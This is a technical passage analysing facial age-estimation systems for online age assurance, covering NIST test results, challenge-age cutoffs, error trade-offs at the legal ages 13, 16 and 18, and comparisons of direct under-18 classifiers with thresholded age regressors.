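| November 2026 | 0.2% (Intellicheck) | 0.3% (Intellicheck) |

These rates combine all the under-age people in NIST's data, who are 14 to 17 years old. 17-year-olds pass much more often than 14-year-olds. On application photographs, the lowest rate for 17-year-olds alone fell from 4.7% in May 2024 to 1.9% in August 2025. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives 1.7%, with a margin of one percentage point, for a Dermalog algorithm in May 2026. This appears to be the same measure, since Biometric Update reported the 4.7% from 2024 under the same heading.

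A cutoff of 25 may therefore still admit more than 1% of 17-year-olds, even with very good software. With a cutoff of 28, which admits fewer, six of the 33 algorithms had a rate below 1% in August 2025, whereas the best rate in May 2024 was 1.5%.

An algorithm that accepts few under-age people in one test may accept many more in another. Biometric Update looked for algorithms that accepted fewer than 1% of under-age people of each sex, on every type of photograph, with a cutoff of 25 for a legal age of 18 and 28 for a legal age of 21. Of 61 algorithms, only Idemia's third submission qualified, with a highest rate of 0.8%. At a cutoff of 25, a new algorithm from Shufti accepted 2.9% of under-age males on border photographs but 13.8% of under-age females.

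Vendors' own tests can give much lower rates. Yoti reports that raising the cutoff from 21 to 25 reduced the share of 14- to 17-year-olds accepted from 1.10% to 0.04%. It measured this on selfies, which resemble the close-cropped pictures it mainly trains on. Yoti cautions that results from different tests are directly comparable only when image conditions are similar. A service whose users take selfies could reasonably give Yoti's figures some weight, but it should measure the rate on its own users' photographs before relying on a buffer.

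### Adults aged 18 to 25

The adults closest to the legal age bear most of the cost of a high cutoff. NIST's tables list the share of 18-, 19- and 20-year-olds whom each algorithm puts at 25 or over as a "false positive rate", because the same tables also serve a legal age of 21. When the legal age is 18, those people are correctly accepted, and everyone else of the same age is a false refusal. The following rates come from the application photographs in the August 2025 edition:

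| Algorithm and cutoff | 17-year-olds accepted | 18-year-olds refused | 20-year-olds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula, 25 | 2.4% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Regula, 28 | 0.5% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Yoti, 25 | 6.7% | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| Yoti, 28 | 1.9% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Viante, 25 | 37.3% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| Viante, 28 | 9.5% | 86.8% | 71.9% |

With Regula's algorithm and a cutoff of 25, the system stops 97.6% of 17-year-olds and 96.0% of 18-year-olds. It hardly distinguishes between the two ages, and almost every 18-year-old has to prove their age another way. Viante's algorithm stops far fewer young adults, but only because it also accepts more than a third of 17-year-olds.

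The table also shows why a service shouldn't compare algorithms at a single cutoff. At a cutoff of 25, Yoti's algorithm makes almost three times as many false accepts as Regula's. With a cutoff of 28, Yoti's accepts slightly fewer 17-year-olds than Regula's does at 25 and refuses more 20-year-olds (92.7% compared with 88.0%). Most of the apparent difference comes from Yoti's higher age estimates, which a higher cutoff can offset. It is fairer to set each algorithm's cutoff to produce the same false accept rate, then compare how many adults each refuses.

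Newer algorithms don't remove this problem. In August 2026, Biometric Update reported that raising the cutoff from 25 to 28 reduced the share of 20-year-olds accepted from 14.0% to 3.6% for a newer ROC algorithm and from 16.4% to 3.7% for a newer Yoti one. With a cutoff of 25, the share of 24-year-olds refused on application photographs, averaged across algorithms, ranged from about 30% of males born in East Africa to 49% of females born in Eastern Europe. On border photographs, it ranged from about 20% to 53%, depending on the group. An algorithm that overestimated age as often as it underestimated it would refuse half of the people who are exactly 25.

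These refusals look less serious when averaged over all adults. If there were equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 71, Regula's algorithm would refuse 6.9% of them at a cutoff of 22, 12.6% at 25, 19.0% at 28 and 25.5% at 31. Refusing everyone aged 18 to 24 and nobody older would turn away about the same share as the cutoff of 25. The share would be several times higher at a service whose adult users are mostly students.

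Hanaoka and colleagues treat refusing an adult younger than the challenge age as an error. They reject the argument that these adults should expect a further check, because the challenge age exists only to compensate for imperfect estimates. On its pages for individual algorithms, however, NIST (2026) uses "false negative" only for people older than the cutoff, so a 20-year-old refused at a cutoff of 25 does not count as an error. A service that wants to know how many of its adult users it will inconvenience has to include these refusals.

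### When the system can ask for more evidence

Besides accepting or refusing someone, many services can treat the case as uncertain and ask for a second photograph or a document. Suppose that this check always gives the right answer, and that the service assigns a loss of 1 to checking anyone, 10 to permanently turning away an adult and 100 to admitting a minor. For a person with probability *p* of being under 18, the expected loss is 100*p* for accepting, 10(1 − *p*) for refusing and 1 for checking. The service minimizes expected loss by accepting people when *p* is below 1%, refusing them when it is above 90% and checking everyone in between.

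If a check costs *K*, the general rule is to accept when *p* < *K*/*F* and refuse when *p* > 1 − *K*/*R*. Without the check, the service in the example would accept anyone whose *p* is below 10/110, or 9.1%. When *K* is small, having the check means the service accepts fewer people immediately and refuses fewer outright. If *K* were more than about 9.1, the check would never be worthwhile.

Real checks make mistakes. If one minor in ten passes by using an older sibling's document, the expected cost of checking becomes 1 + 10*p*. The upper limit for immediate acceptance rises only from a 1% to a 1.1% probability that the person is a minor. The threshold for outright refusal falls much further, from 90% to 45%, because checking people who are probably minors gives them a second chance to get in.

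A direct classifier can produce the third outcome by applying two cutoffs to the same score, without retraining. The score must be calibrated near both cutoffs. But a score of 0.5 doesn't show which further check would help. It could come from a sharp photograph of someone who looks almost exactly 18, or from a blurred one of someone who could be 12 or 24. A better photograph could resolve the blurred case, while the person who looks 18 needs to show a document. An age-distribution model distinguishes the two cases because its predicted distribution is narrow for the sharp photograph and wide for the blurred one.

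A plain regressor needs two cutoff ages, one for accepting people and one for refusing them. If the limits on the probability of being under 18 are 1% and 90%, a spread of three years means accepting from 25 and refusing below 14.2. With a spread of five years, the cutoffs are 29.6 and 11.6. A service that uses 25 and 14.2 for every photograph will accept and refuse too many people with unclear images without checking them. The best band is also asymmetric when one error is worse than the other. Athar and colleagues' symmetric band around 18 suits a service for which both errors are equally bad.

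A standard challenge-age policy lets anyone estimated to be below the challenge age try a further check instead of refusing them outright, so its final error rate depends heavily on that check. With Regula's algorithm and a cutoff of 25, 2.4% of 17-year-olds pass on their photograph. If the other 97.6% all try a document check that a tenth of them can fool, about 12.2% of 17-year-olds get in. Raising the cutoff to 28 reduces this total only to about 10.5%, while sending almost every 18- to 20-year-old to the document check. In this example, improving the document check would protect more minors than raising the cutoff.

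## Serving ages 13, 16 and 18 from one system

An international service may have to apply several legal ages to the same users. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children and services that actually know a user is under 13. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required many social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to keep out people under 18.

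Companies also set their own age limits. According to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), chatbot providers' privacy policies typically prohibit children from using their products, but the protections depend on the provider actually knowing how old its users are.

### What a new legal age costs

When a service that already checks for 18 has to add a check for 16, the developer of a direct classifier needs new labels. If the training records contain ages, relabelling is easy. If they contain only "under 18" and "18 or over", the developer can still use the adults' records, because every adult is also over 16, but would have to find out whether each minor is under 16. Minors are usually the smallest group in the data. The developer would then have to train, calibrate and test a new model.

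With an age regressor, the developer can keep the same model and choose a new cutoff for each legal age, but each new cutoff needs the same test as a new classifier. With either design, a service with legal ages of 13, 16 and 18 would need about 300 verified people aged 12, 300 aged 15 and 300 aged 17 to rule out a false accept rate much above 1% just below each legal age. The regressor saves a training run, which takes little work when exact ages are on file, but the developer still has to recruit children with verified ages.

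Public test results only partly fill this gap. NIST's pages on individual algorithms plot false accepts of 16-year-olds against the cutoff, and their table of yes/no accuracy covers only a legal age of 18. A service with a legal age of 16 needs the curve for 15-year-olds, who are the hardest underage users to stop.

### Moving a cutoff from one age to another

A developer might hope to skip the new test by moving the cutoff along with the legal age. If 25 works for 18, then 23 should work for 16. Hanaoka and colleagues express this as a rough rule:

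FPR(*A*, *T*) ≈ FPR(*A* + *k*, *T* + *k*)

Here FPR(*A*, *T*) is the share of people aged *A* whom the algorithm estimates at *T* or over, and *k* is the number of years by which both move. The rule would be exact if the errors had the same distribution at every age. A 17-year-old passes a cutoff of 25 when the algorithm overestimates their age by at least eight years, and so does a 20-year-old at a cutoff of 28. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that the rule holds only approximately and prefer measurements. Their 2024 results for application photographs allow a direct check:

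| Algorithm | 17-year-olds accepted at 25 | 20-year-olds accepted at 28 |
|---|---|---|
| ROC | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Unissey | 19.1% | 19.4% |
| Incode | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Yoti | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| Dermalog | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| Neurotechnology | 35.3% | 19.1% |

The rule works well for the first three algorithms and badly for the last. A service that had tested Neurotechnology's algorithm only for a legal age of 21 would expect about 19% of 17-year-olds to pass at a cutoff of 25, but almost twice that share would pass.

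Stricter limits give similar results. The next table shows the cutoff each algorithm needed to keep false accepts below 1% among people one year under the legal age, with the buffer over the legal age in brackets.

| Algorithm | Legal age 16 | Legal age 18 | Legal age 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 25 (9) | 29 (11) | 32 (11) |
| ROC | 28 (12) | 30 (12) | 33 (12) |
| Yoti | 29 (13) | 32 (14) | 36 (15) |
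| Unissey | 30 (14) | 32 (14) | 35 (14) |
| Dermalog | 30 (14) | 32 (14) | 34 (13) |
| Neurotechnology | 32 (16) | 33 (15) | 34 (13) |

A developer using ROC's or Unissey's algorithm could have copied the buffer from one legal age to another. With Incode's algorithm, copying the 11-year buffer from 18 to 16 gives a cutoff of 27 when 25 would be enough, so the service would refuse more people than necessary. Copying the nine-year buffer from 16 to 18 also gives 27, two years below the 29 needed.

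Raising the legal age from 16 to 21 raises the necessary cutoff by seven years for Incode but only two for Neurotechnology. Incode's errors grow with age. Its MAE was 3.0 years for people aged 18 to 24, higher than for either sex at 14 to 17. The high end of Neurotechnology's estimates barely rises over the late teens, so a cutoff that stops almost all 15-year-olds needs to be only slightly higher to stop almost all 20-year-olds.

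Some newer algorithms follow the rule more closely. In the August 2025 edition, Hanaoka and colleagues give cutoffs of 27, 30 and 33 for Yoti's newest algorithm, or buffers of 11, 12 and 12 years above the legal ages of 16, 18 and 21. Youverse's algorithm needed a 12-year buffer at all three ages. A developer can use the rule to make a first guess at a cutoff, but still has to test the regressor at each new legal age.

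None of these figures covers a legal age of 13, because the youngest people in the application photographs are 14. A 12-year buffer would put the cutoff at 25, which would send almost every teenager to a further check. A legal age of 13 may need a smaller buffer, because algorithms tend to make smaller errors on children. On visa photographs taken in Mexico, Hanaoka and colleagues found that the most accurate algorithm had an MAE of 0.34 years for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. But neither figure measures how often a 12-year-old is judged to be 13 or older.

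Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* gives two figures for ages closer to that boundary. An algorithm Yoti submitted in September 2024 had a false positive rate of 8.3% for children aged 8 to 12 and a true positive rate of 57% for those aged 13 to 16. "Positive" presumably means an estimate inside the 13-to-16 range, since one of the uses NIST has in mind is a chat room for teenagers. If so, the chat room would let in about one in twelve of the younger children and shut out 43% of the teenagers.

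Buffers would not work for such a chat room, which should admit people from their 13th birthday until their 17th. Raising the lower limit by two years to keep out children and lowering the upper limit by two years to keep out adults would set both limits at 15, so no estimate would pass.

The best algorithm may also differ between legal ages. In NIST results described by Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*, Yoti had the lowest MAE for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the lowest false positive rate at a cutoff of 25. Those are different measures, so the results don't prove that the ranking changes with age, but a service still has reason to check the results for its own legal age before choosing a supplier.

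### Who gets refused at 16

A strict cutoff is harder to justify for a legal age of 16 than for 18. With Incode's 2024 algorithm and a cutoff of 25, only 3.1% of 16-year-olds and 17.1% of 20-year-olds would pass. The rest would need another way to prove they are at least 16.

KGI's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) points out that many users, especially minors, have no government-issued identity document. A false refusal does more harm at a legal age of 16 than at 18, because a wrongly refused adult can often show a driving licence, while a wrongly refused 16-year-old may have no document to show.

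A service might tolerate more false accepts when checking for a minimum age of 16. Incode's cutoff for a 10% false-accept rate among 15-year-olds is 19, which would admit many more of the people entitled to an account.

Setting a separate tolerance for each legal age can produce contradictory decisions, though. If a service allowed 1% false accepts at 16 but 10% at 18, Incode's cutoffs would be 25 and 23. A person with an estimated age of 24 would count as old enough for adult material but too young for an account with a minimum age of 16. Both decisions use the same estimate, so to avoid this contradiction the service has to make sure that the cutoffs rise with the legal age.

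### How faces change between 13 and 18

In the early teens, the bones of the face are still growing. The jaw and nose lengthen, and the eyes take up a smaller share of the face. Puberty gives many boys a heavier brow and the first facial hair. By 18 most of this growth is over, especially in girls, and an 18-year-old differs from a 20-year-old mainly in skin texture, facial fat and beard growth.

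A feature is more useful for estimating age when it changes a lot per year relative to how much it varies among people of the same age. For example, a facial measurement might have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres at each age. If it grows by 2 millimetres a year around 13, one standard deviation equals two years of growth. If it grows by only half a millimetre a year around 18, one standard deviation equals eight years of growth, and the model needs other cues.

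Age 13 is still a hard boundary to judge, despite faster growth, because children start puberty at ages that differ by several years. One 13-year-old can look like a typical 11-year-old and another like a typical 15-year-old. Girls also tend to start puberty earlier than boys, which may partly explain why Incode's 2024 algorithm estimated that 3.3% of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over, compared with 0.6% of boys. Earlier puberty can't fully explain such differences, because Neurotechnology's algorithm made this error more often with boys (24.8%) than with girls (17.8%).

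A direct classifier for 18 is therefore a poor substitute for one at 13. In principle, a service could try to reuse it by moving its probability cutoff, since the classifier should give a 12-year-old a higher probability of being under 18 than a 15-year-old. With a spread of two years, the correct probabilities for people with mean ages of 12 and 15 are 0.999 and 0.933. But both scores already produce a very low loss on a minor, so training does little to make that difference accurate, and the network may never learn the cues that separate the two ages.

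### Separate classifiers and shared networks

The most direct solution is to train one classifier for each legal age. The developer can then choose the training data, weighting and cutoff separately for 13, 16 and 18. NIST's current test allows this approach. In their 2025 instructions to companies, Hanaoka and colleagues define an optional function that receives a photograph and an age threshold of 13, 16, 18, 21 or 25, and returns a score for how likely the person is to be above that threshold. An algorithm may use special processing for certain age groups. Scores for different thresholds don't have to agree or use the same scale.

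Independent classifiers can contradict each other. Suppose one gives a person a 0.40 probability of being under 16 and another gives the same person a 0.35 probability of being under 18. Everyone under 16 is also under 18, so the second probability shouldn't be lower than the first. Subtracting the first from the second would give the person a −0.05 probability of being 16 or 17. If the service used a probability cutoff of 0.38 for both ages, it would refuse this person as under 16 and accept them as an adult.

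Ordinary estimation error is enough to put the classifiers' scores in the wrong order. If the true probabilities are 0.10 apart and each classifier has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, this happens for about 8% of people. If the true probabilities are only 0.02 apart, it happens for about 39%.

A multi-head model, such as Gaul and colleagues' network, makes it easier to add a legal age. Each output, or head, applies its own weights to the same shared features, so the developer can train a head for the new age and leave the rest of the network unchanged. With 512 shared features, a simple head has 512 weights and one constant to train. This takes much less training than a new network, but it works only if the existing features contain the cues needed for the new age. Features trained for 18 and 21 may carry little information about the difference between 12 and 13.

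Because the heads use the same features, they tend to make similar mistakes. This makes contradictions rarer, but the design doesn't prevent them. If a blurred photograph makes someone look older, both the under-16 and under-18 scores are likely to fall. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the 8% in the example above drops to about 0.1%, and the 39% to about 26%.

The developer can repair a contradiction by replacing both scores with their average, here 0.375. If the true probabilities were 0.36 and 0.39, this would reduce each error from 0.04 to 0.015. More generally, averaging two scores that are in the wrong order never increases their total squared error, as long as the true probabilities are in the right order.

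The repair has to come after calibration, because calibrating each output separately can make consistent scores inconsistent. For example, a person might score 0.10 for being under 16 and 0.15 for being under 18. If the under-16 output is overconfident and Platt scaling halves its logit, that score rises to 0.25. If the under-18 output needs no correction, its score stays at 0.15, and the person is now rated more likely to be under 16 than under 18, which is impossible.

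### Asking "older than *k*?" at every age

An ordinal model can serve all three legal ages because it has a yes/no output for each age. In OR-CNN, a method described in *Unraveling the Age Estimation Puzzle* (Paplhám and Franc, 2023), the output for age *k* is trained to predict whether the person is older than *k*. If ages are whole numbers, a 16-year-old is a "yes" example for every output up to "older than 15?" and a "no" example from "older than 16?" onwards. The probability of being under 18 is 1 minus the output for "older than 17?". The model already has the outputs needed for 13 and 16 ("older than 12?" and "older than 15?"), so a new legal age needs no new output or training.

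The same outputs also give an estimated age:

mean age = P(*a* > 0) + P(*a* > 1) + P(*a* > 2) + …

If the model is certain that someone is 16, the sixteen questions from "older than 0?" to "older than 15?" each contribute 1 and the rest contribute 0, for a total of 16. An ordinal model is therefore both a direct classifier for every age and an age regressor.

OR-CNN's outputs can still contradict each other. A later method called CORAL prevents this by using the same weights for every question. The network calculates one score *g* for the image, and only a constant *b*ₖ differs between questions:

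P(*a* > *k*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*g* + *b*ₖ)))

The constants fall as *k* rises, so the probability of being older than 17 can never exceed the probability of being older than 15. This property is called rank consistency.

CORAL gains consistency, but it reduces each image to a single number, *g*, so two images with the same probability at 18 must have the same probability at every other age. Consider a sharp photograph and a blurred one. The possible ages have a mean of 18 for both, but a spread of two years for the sharp one and five for the blurred one. Each person has a 0.50 probability of being under 18, but the probability of being under 16 should be 0.16 for the sharp photograph and 0.34 for the blurred one. CORAL must give both the same probability, which might be a compromise of 0.25. For decisions, CORAL is equivalent to an age regressor that has learned a suitable cutoff for each legal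 age, and it has the same difficulty with images of varying clarity.

An age-distribution model with one probability per year of age avoids both problems. Its total for 18 includes its total for 16:

P(under 18) = P(under 16) + P(age 16) + P(age 17)

Probabilities can't be negative, so the total probability of being under 18 is never smaller than the total for 16. For a teenagers' chat room, the service adds the probabilities from 13 to 16. The model can also give the sharp and the blurred photograph different spreads of probability across ages. As with the other designs, the totals may be badly calibrated at one legal age even if they are accurate at another, so each needs its own test. If the service corrects each total separately, the total for 16 can again exceed the total for 18.

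The evidence that ordinal models are more accurate is weak. In Paplhám and Franc's comparison, OR-CNN was among the specialised methods that did not significantly beat ordinary cross-entropy after pre-training. It was significantly better when training started from random weights, so an ordinal model may help a developer who has little data and no suitable pre-trained network. But Paplhám and Franc measured the improvement in MAE, not in errors at 13, 16 or 18.

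### Age bins

Some models sort people into broad age groups, or bins. FairFace, a network designed to be similarly accurate across races, uses the bins 0–2, 3–9, 10–19, 20–29 and so on. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used FairFace and several other age estimators as child detectors, to remove images of anyone under 18 from the training data of image generators. When a model returned an age, they compared it with 18. FairFace has no boundary at 18, so they counted everyone in the 10–19 bin as a child.

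With that rule, even a network that always chose the right bin would classify every 18- and 19-year-old as a child. Counting the bin as adult would be far worse, because it would miss everyone from 10 to 17. The other legal ages have the same problem:

| Legal age | If 10–19 counts as under age | If 10–19 counts as old enough |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Refuses everyone aged 13 to 19 | Accepts everyone aged 10 to 12 |
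| 16 | Refuses everyone aged 16 to 19 | Accepts everyone aged 10 to 15 |
| 18 | Refuses everyone aged 18 or 19 | Accepts everyone aged 10 to 17 |

Counting the whole bin as children is the cautious choice for a filter meant to remove children. A service that used the same rule would wrongly refuse the young adults closest to its legal age. More training photographs wouldn't help, because an 11-year-old and a 19-year-old have the same label.

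A developer who can see the probability of each bin can do somewhat better. With a spread of three years, someone with a mean age of 18 has a 25% chance of being 20 or over, compared with 9% for someone with a mean age of 16. The total probability of the bins from 20 upwards therefore helps to separate people near 18. The developer is in effect using a direct classifier for a legal age of 20 and moving its cutoff. This works less well for 13 and 16, which are further from the bin edge at 20.

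Amazon's Rekognition service returns an age range for each face, and Creţu and colleagues counted the person as a child if the midpoint was below 18. Ranges of 17 to 21 and 9 to 29 both have a midpoint of 19, so both would count as adult, although the second includes many more ages under 18. A service meant to keep minors out could instead require the lower end of the range to be at least 18. To know the risk of admitting a minor, it would have to measure how often people with such ranges are under age.

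Bins can work if their edges match the legal ages. A network with four outputs, for under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over, might give a person probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.60. Adding them in order gives a 0.05 probability of being under 13, 0.25 of being under 16 and 0.40 of being under 18. The probability of being under a lower age can never exceed the probability of being under a higher one. But if a country later set a legal age of 15, the new boundary would fall inside the 13 to 15 bin, and the developer would have to relabel the data and train the network again.

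## What direct comparisons have found

A direct classifier learns a simpler quantity than an age regressor, but the regressor has more informative labels. Only experiments can establish which makes fewer errors on real photographs. A fair experiment trains both on the same data and compares them at the same false accept rate.

### NIST's test of yes/no functions

In their 2024 evaluation, Hanaoka and colleagues let each company submit one function that estimated age and another that took a photograph and an age limit and returned true or false. The second was meant to let companies submit a classifier built for that limit, but none of the six did. Five had the second function run their age estimator and return true if the estimate was at or above the limit, so the two functions' false accept rates matched, apart from a difference of 0.1 percentage points in one of Yoti's figures.

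Unissey's two functions gave different results. The table shows the share of people aged 14 to 17 whom each one accepted at a limit of 25:

| Photographs | Age estimator | Yes/no function |
|---|---|---|
| Application, males | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| Application, females | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| Border, males | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Border, females | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Unissey's yes/no function also relied on its age estimator. It returned true only for estimates *above* 25, which meant 26 or over because the estimator gives ages in whole years. This one-year increase in the cutoff accounts for the entire drop of more than 40% in false accepts, so these numbers don't show that a dedicated classifier works better. The higher cutoff would also turn away every adult with an estimate of exactly 25.

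Hanaoka and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence "(yet)" that a classifier can outperform an age estimator on this task. But none of the six entries they tested was a dedicated classifier, so their test couldn't have provided evidence either way.

Even a real classifier would have been hard to judge if it gave only true or false answers. Suppose a classifier accepts 3% of minors and 60% of young adults, while an age estimator with a cutoff of 25 accepts 5% of minors and 70% of young adults. The classifier is stricter, but judging whether it is better requires knowing what percentage of young adults it would accept if it also accepted 5% of minors.

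NIST's April 2025 interface removes this obstacle, because the optional function now returns a score. Hanaoka and colleagues can vary the cutoff on that score until it accepts 5% of minors, then count the adults who pass. However, a company can still return its age estimate as the score, since a higher estimate also means the person is more likely to be over the limit. The two functions would then have the same trade-off between false accepts and false refusals.

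The August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues still includes a table that compares the two functions' false accepts at a limit of 25. Any difference in such a table, like Unissey's, needs a check on whether the function that accepts fewer minors also refuses more adults. If one company's classifier did better than another company's age estimator, that would not settle which design is better, because the companies train on different photographs. A comparison would be more informative if one company trained both functions on the same data.

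### Adding an under-18 output to an age network

Gaul and colleagues controlled the training themselves. They combined six public collections into 303,075 training photographs, and removed 2,777 that had clearly wrong ages or didn't show a real face. All the versions in their main comparison used the same pre-trained image encoder, FaRL. They left its 87 million parameters unchanged and trained only the layers after it, which have fewer than a million. One version had only an age output. Others also had an under-18 output, or four yes/no outputs for ages 12, 15, 18 and 21.

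They tested these versions on two sets of photographs. The main set has 38,924 from seven collections, and the harder one has 20,560 selected for unusual poses, strong facial expressions or poor image quality. For each version, they set the cutoff to catch 99% of the minors in the main set (a 1% false accept rate). The age-only network needed a cutoff of 32, and 45.4% of the people it flagged were minors. When they added an under-18 output and used its score instead, the share rose to 58.3%.

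For every 100 minors in the main test, both networks catch 99. The age-only network also wrongly flags about 119 adults, while the network with the under-18 output wrongly flags about 71, or 40% fewer. On the harder photographs, with the same cutoffs, the age-only network flags about 162 adults per 100 minors, compared with about 104 for the network with the under-18 output. The latter also misses slightly fewer minors, 1.6% compared with 1.9%.

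However, the age-only network's decision used its mean age, so part of the improvement may come from switching to a probability, as explained earlier. Cleaned labels are a less likely cause, because Gaul and colleagues list them as a setting common to all the networks in this comparison, which appears to include the age-only one.

Wrong age labels on the test photographs could also partly explain the high age cutoff. A system that must catch 99% of the people labelled as minors can miss only 1% of them. If 2% were really adults with wrong birth dates, the cutoff would have to rise until it caught half of those adults. Gaul and colleagues removed only 114 of the 109,089 photographs in their full test collection, and they deliberately kept doubtful cases.

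When the false accept rate for all minors is 1%, the rate for 17-year-olds may be much higher, because the main test includes many young children, who are easy to recognise. If a tenth of the minors were 17 and every missed minor was 17, then 10% of 17-year-olds would pass. Two networks could therefore have the same false accept rate overall but very different rates for 17-year-olds.

### How the gain depends on the training photographs

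Gaul and colleagues repeated the comparison with two changes, made separately and together: removing CACD2000, the collection with unreliable ages, and balancing the sampling by age. The table gives the number of adults flagged for every 100 minors in the main test, calculated from the published precision and F2, a score that weights recall more than precision. It also gives the gain in F2.

| Training data | Age output only | With under-18 output | Gain in F2 |
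|---|---|---|---|
| All six collections | 119 | 71 | 0.068 |
| All six, age-balanced | 111 | 71 | 0.056 |
| Without CACD2000 | 95 | 85 | 0.015 |
| Without CACD2000, age-balanced | 95 | 70 | 0.037 |

In every row, adding the under-18 output reduces the number of adults wrongly flagged as under 18, by between 10 and 48. The reduction is largest when training uses all six collections without balancing, which is also where the age-only network does worst. Without CACD2000, the gap shrinks because the age-only network does better and the network with the under-18 output does worse.

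One possible explanation for this is that yes/no labels are less sensitive to wrong ages, as discussed earlier. Another is that the under-18 output made better use of training photographs similar to the test photographs. CACD2000 supplies 27% of the main test photographs, and when a network is trained without that collection, its mean absolute error (MAE) on CACD2000 rises from 4.39 to 6.28 years.

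The harder test gives some evidence that familiarity with similar photographs was not the main cause. Only 11% of its photographs come from CACD2000, so an advantage due mainly to familiarity should have been smaller there. Yet the under-18 output raised F2 by 0.075 when the training data included CACD2000 and by 0.021 when it did not.

The comparison in the paper's abstract overstates the effect of the yes/no outputs. The age-only network had an F2 of 0.801, and the final network scored 0.857. But besides its four yes/no outputs, the final network has no CACD2000 in its training data, age-balanced sampling, an age gap and different layers after the encoder. An age-only network trained without CACD2000 and with age-balanced sampling scored 0.833, so less than half of the reported improvement remains when both networks use the same data and sampling. On the harder test, the improvement falls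 from 0.091 to 0.063.

Gaul and colleagues' single-output experiment allows a closer comparison between a direct classifier and a thresholded age estimate. The networks in the next table were all trained with age-balanced sampling, without CACD2000 and without an age gap.

| What the decision uses | F2, main test | F2, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age, from a network with only an age output | 0.833 | 0.770 |
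| Under-18 score, from a network with no other output | about 0.86 | 0.791 |
| Under-18 score, from a network that also has an age output | 0.870 | 0.807 |
| Under-18 score, from a network with an age output and four yes/no outputs | 0.875 | 0.813 |

On both tests, the direct classifier scored higher than the thresholded mean, and an under-18 output that shares its network with an age output scored higher still. The classifier's final layers differ slightly from those of the other three networks. A network with the same final layers as the classifier, an age output and all four yes/no outputs scored 0.869 and 0.809, so this difference doesn't change the ranking.

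Each design's score differs from the next by only about 0.01 to 0.03. The results for different age gaps, described earlier, varied by more than that. Gaul and colleagues give one score for each version, so readers can't tell how much it would change if the same network were trained again. The order of the designs fits the theory, but the evidence for each step is weak. The table also has no result for using the total probability below 18, which might perform as well as the direct classifier or better.

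### Results at 12, 15 and 21

The yes/no outputs made a much larger difference at the younger legal ages. The next table compares F2 on the main test for the age-only network and the network with four yes/no outputs, both without age-balanced sampling.

| Legal age | All six collections: age only | All six collections: four outputs | Without CACD2000: age only | Without CACD2000: four outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
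| 12 | 0.748 | 0.960 | 0.905 | 0.961 |
| 15 | 0.752 | 0.929 | 0.831 | 0.947 |
| 18 | 0.801 | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| 21 | 0.846 | 0.885 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

Without CACD2000, and with cutoffs again set to catch 99% of those under the legal age, the age-only network flags about 48 older people for every 100 children under 12, while the network with four outputs flags about 16. The difference is smaller at a legal age of 21, where the age-only network flags 81 and the four-output network flags 71.

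Gaul and colleagues attribute the higher scores at 12 to the rapid change of children's faces. That explains why the task is easier, but not why the age-only network does so much worse at it. Thresholding the mean predicted age may be part of the reason. Suppose a network, given a poor photograph of an 8-year-old, assigns a probability of 0.7 to age 8 and 0.3 to age 40. The mean is 17.6, so an age cutoff that flags this child also flags everyone who is clearly 15. A well-trained under-12 output would give the child a score of 0.7 and the 15-year-olds a score near zero. Adding up the network's probabilities for ages below 12 would separate them just as well, without a new output.

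Adding an output for one legal age doesn't reliably improve decisions at another. Without CACD2000, adding only an under-18 output lowered F2 at 12 from 0.905 to 0.847. With CACD2000 still excluded and age-balanced sampling used, the same addition raised it from 0.843 to 0.926. Because this network has no under-12 output, its decisions at 12 presumably came from the age estimate. Such large changes in opposite directions are hard to explain by the design alone. A cutoff that must catch 99% of children depends on the few hardest photographs, and small differences in training can greatly change the network's outputs for them.

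Extra yes/no outputs also don't reliably improve numeric age estimates, although Gaul and colleagues conclude that the MAE improves as soon as a network has one or more. When they added four outputs, the MAE fell from 4.18 to 3.92 years with all six collections, but rose from 4.15 to 4.17 with age-balanced sampling of the same photographs.

### The 2018 adulthood classifier

In an earlier paper, *Are you eligible?* (2018), a direct classifier did much better than an age estimate. One network first learns to describe each face with a set of numbers, called features. An added term in the loss pulls each minor's features towards the average for minors, and each adult's towards the average for adults. A second network then uses the features to classify the person as a minor or an adult.

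The paper compares this classifier with Face++, a commercial age estimator, by converting Face++'s estimates into "adult" or "minor". The accuracy figures are the average of the accuracy for minors and the accuracy for adults:

| Test photographs | Classifier | Face++ |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ethnicity dataset | 92.09% | 78.41% |
| MORPH, police mugshots of people aged 16 and over | 73.13% | 57.23% |

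On the mugshots, the classifier accepted only 3.9% of the minors as adults, while Face++ accepted nearly 80%. But the average accuracies imply that the classifier also refused about half of the adults, compared with about 6% for Face++. With a higher age cutoff, Face++ would have accepted fewer minors but refused more adults. We can't tell from the reported accuracies whether it would then have matched the classifier.

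Some of the classifier's strictness comes from its training set, which contained equal numbers of minors and adults, although only about 2% of the test mugshots showed minors. Rebalancing the classes this way without correcting for it raises the scores for being under 18.

On the Multi-Ethnicity dataset, the classifier accepted 9.35% of minors and refused 6.48% of adults, while Face++ accepted 22.97% of minors and refused about 20% of adults. Because the classifier made fewer errors of both kinds, the choice of cutoff can't explain the whole difference. The training data might explain it, since the classifier learned from photographs in the same collections as the test, whereas Face++ was an off-the-shelf product trained on other data.

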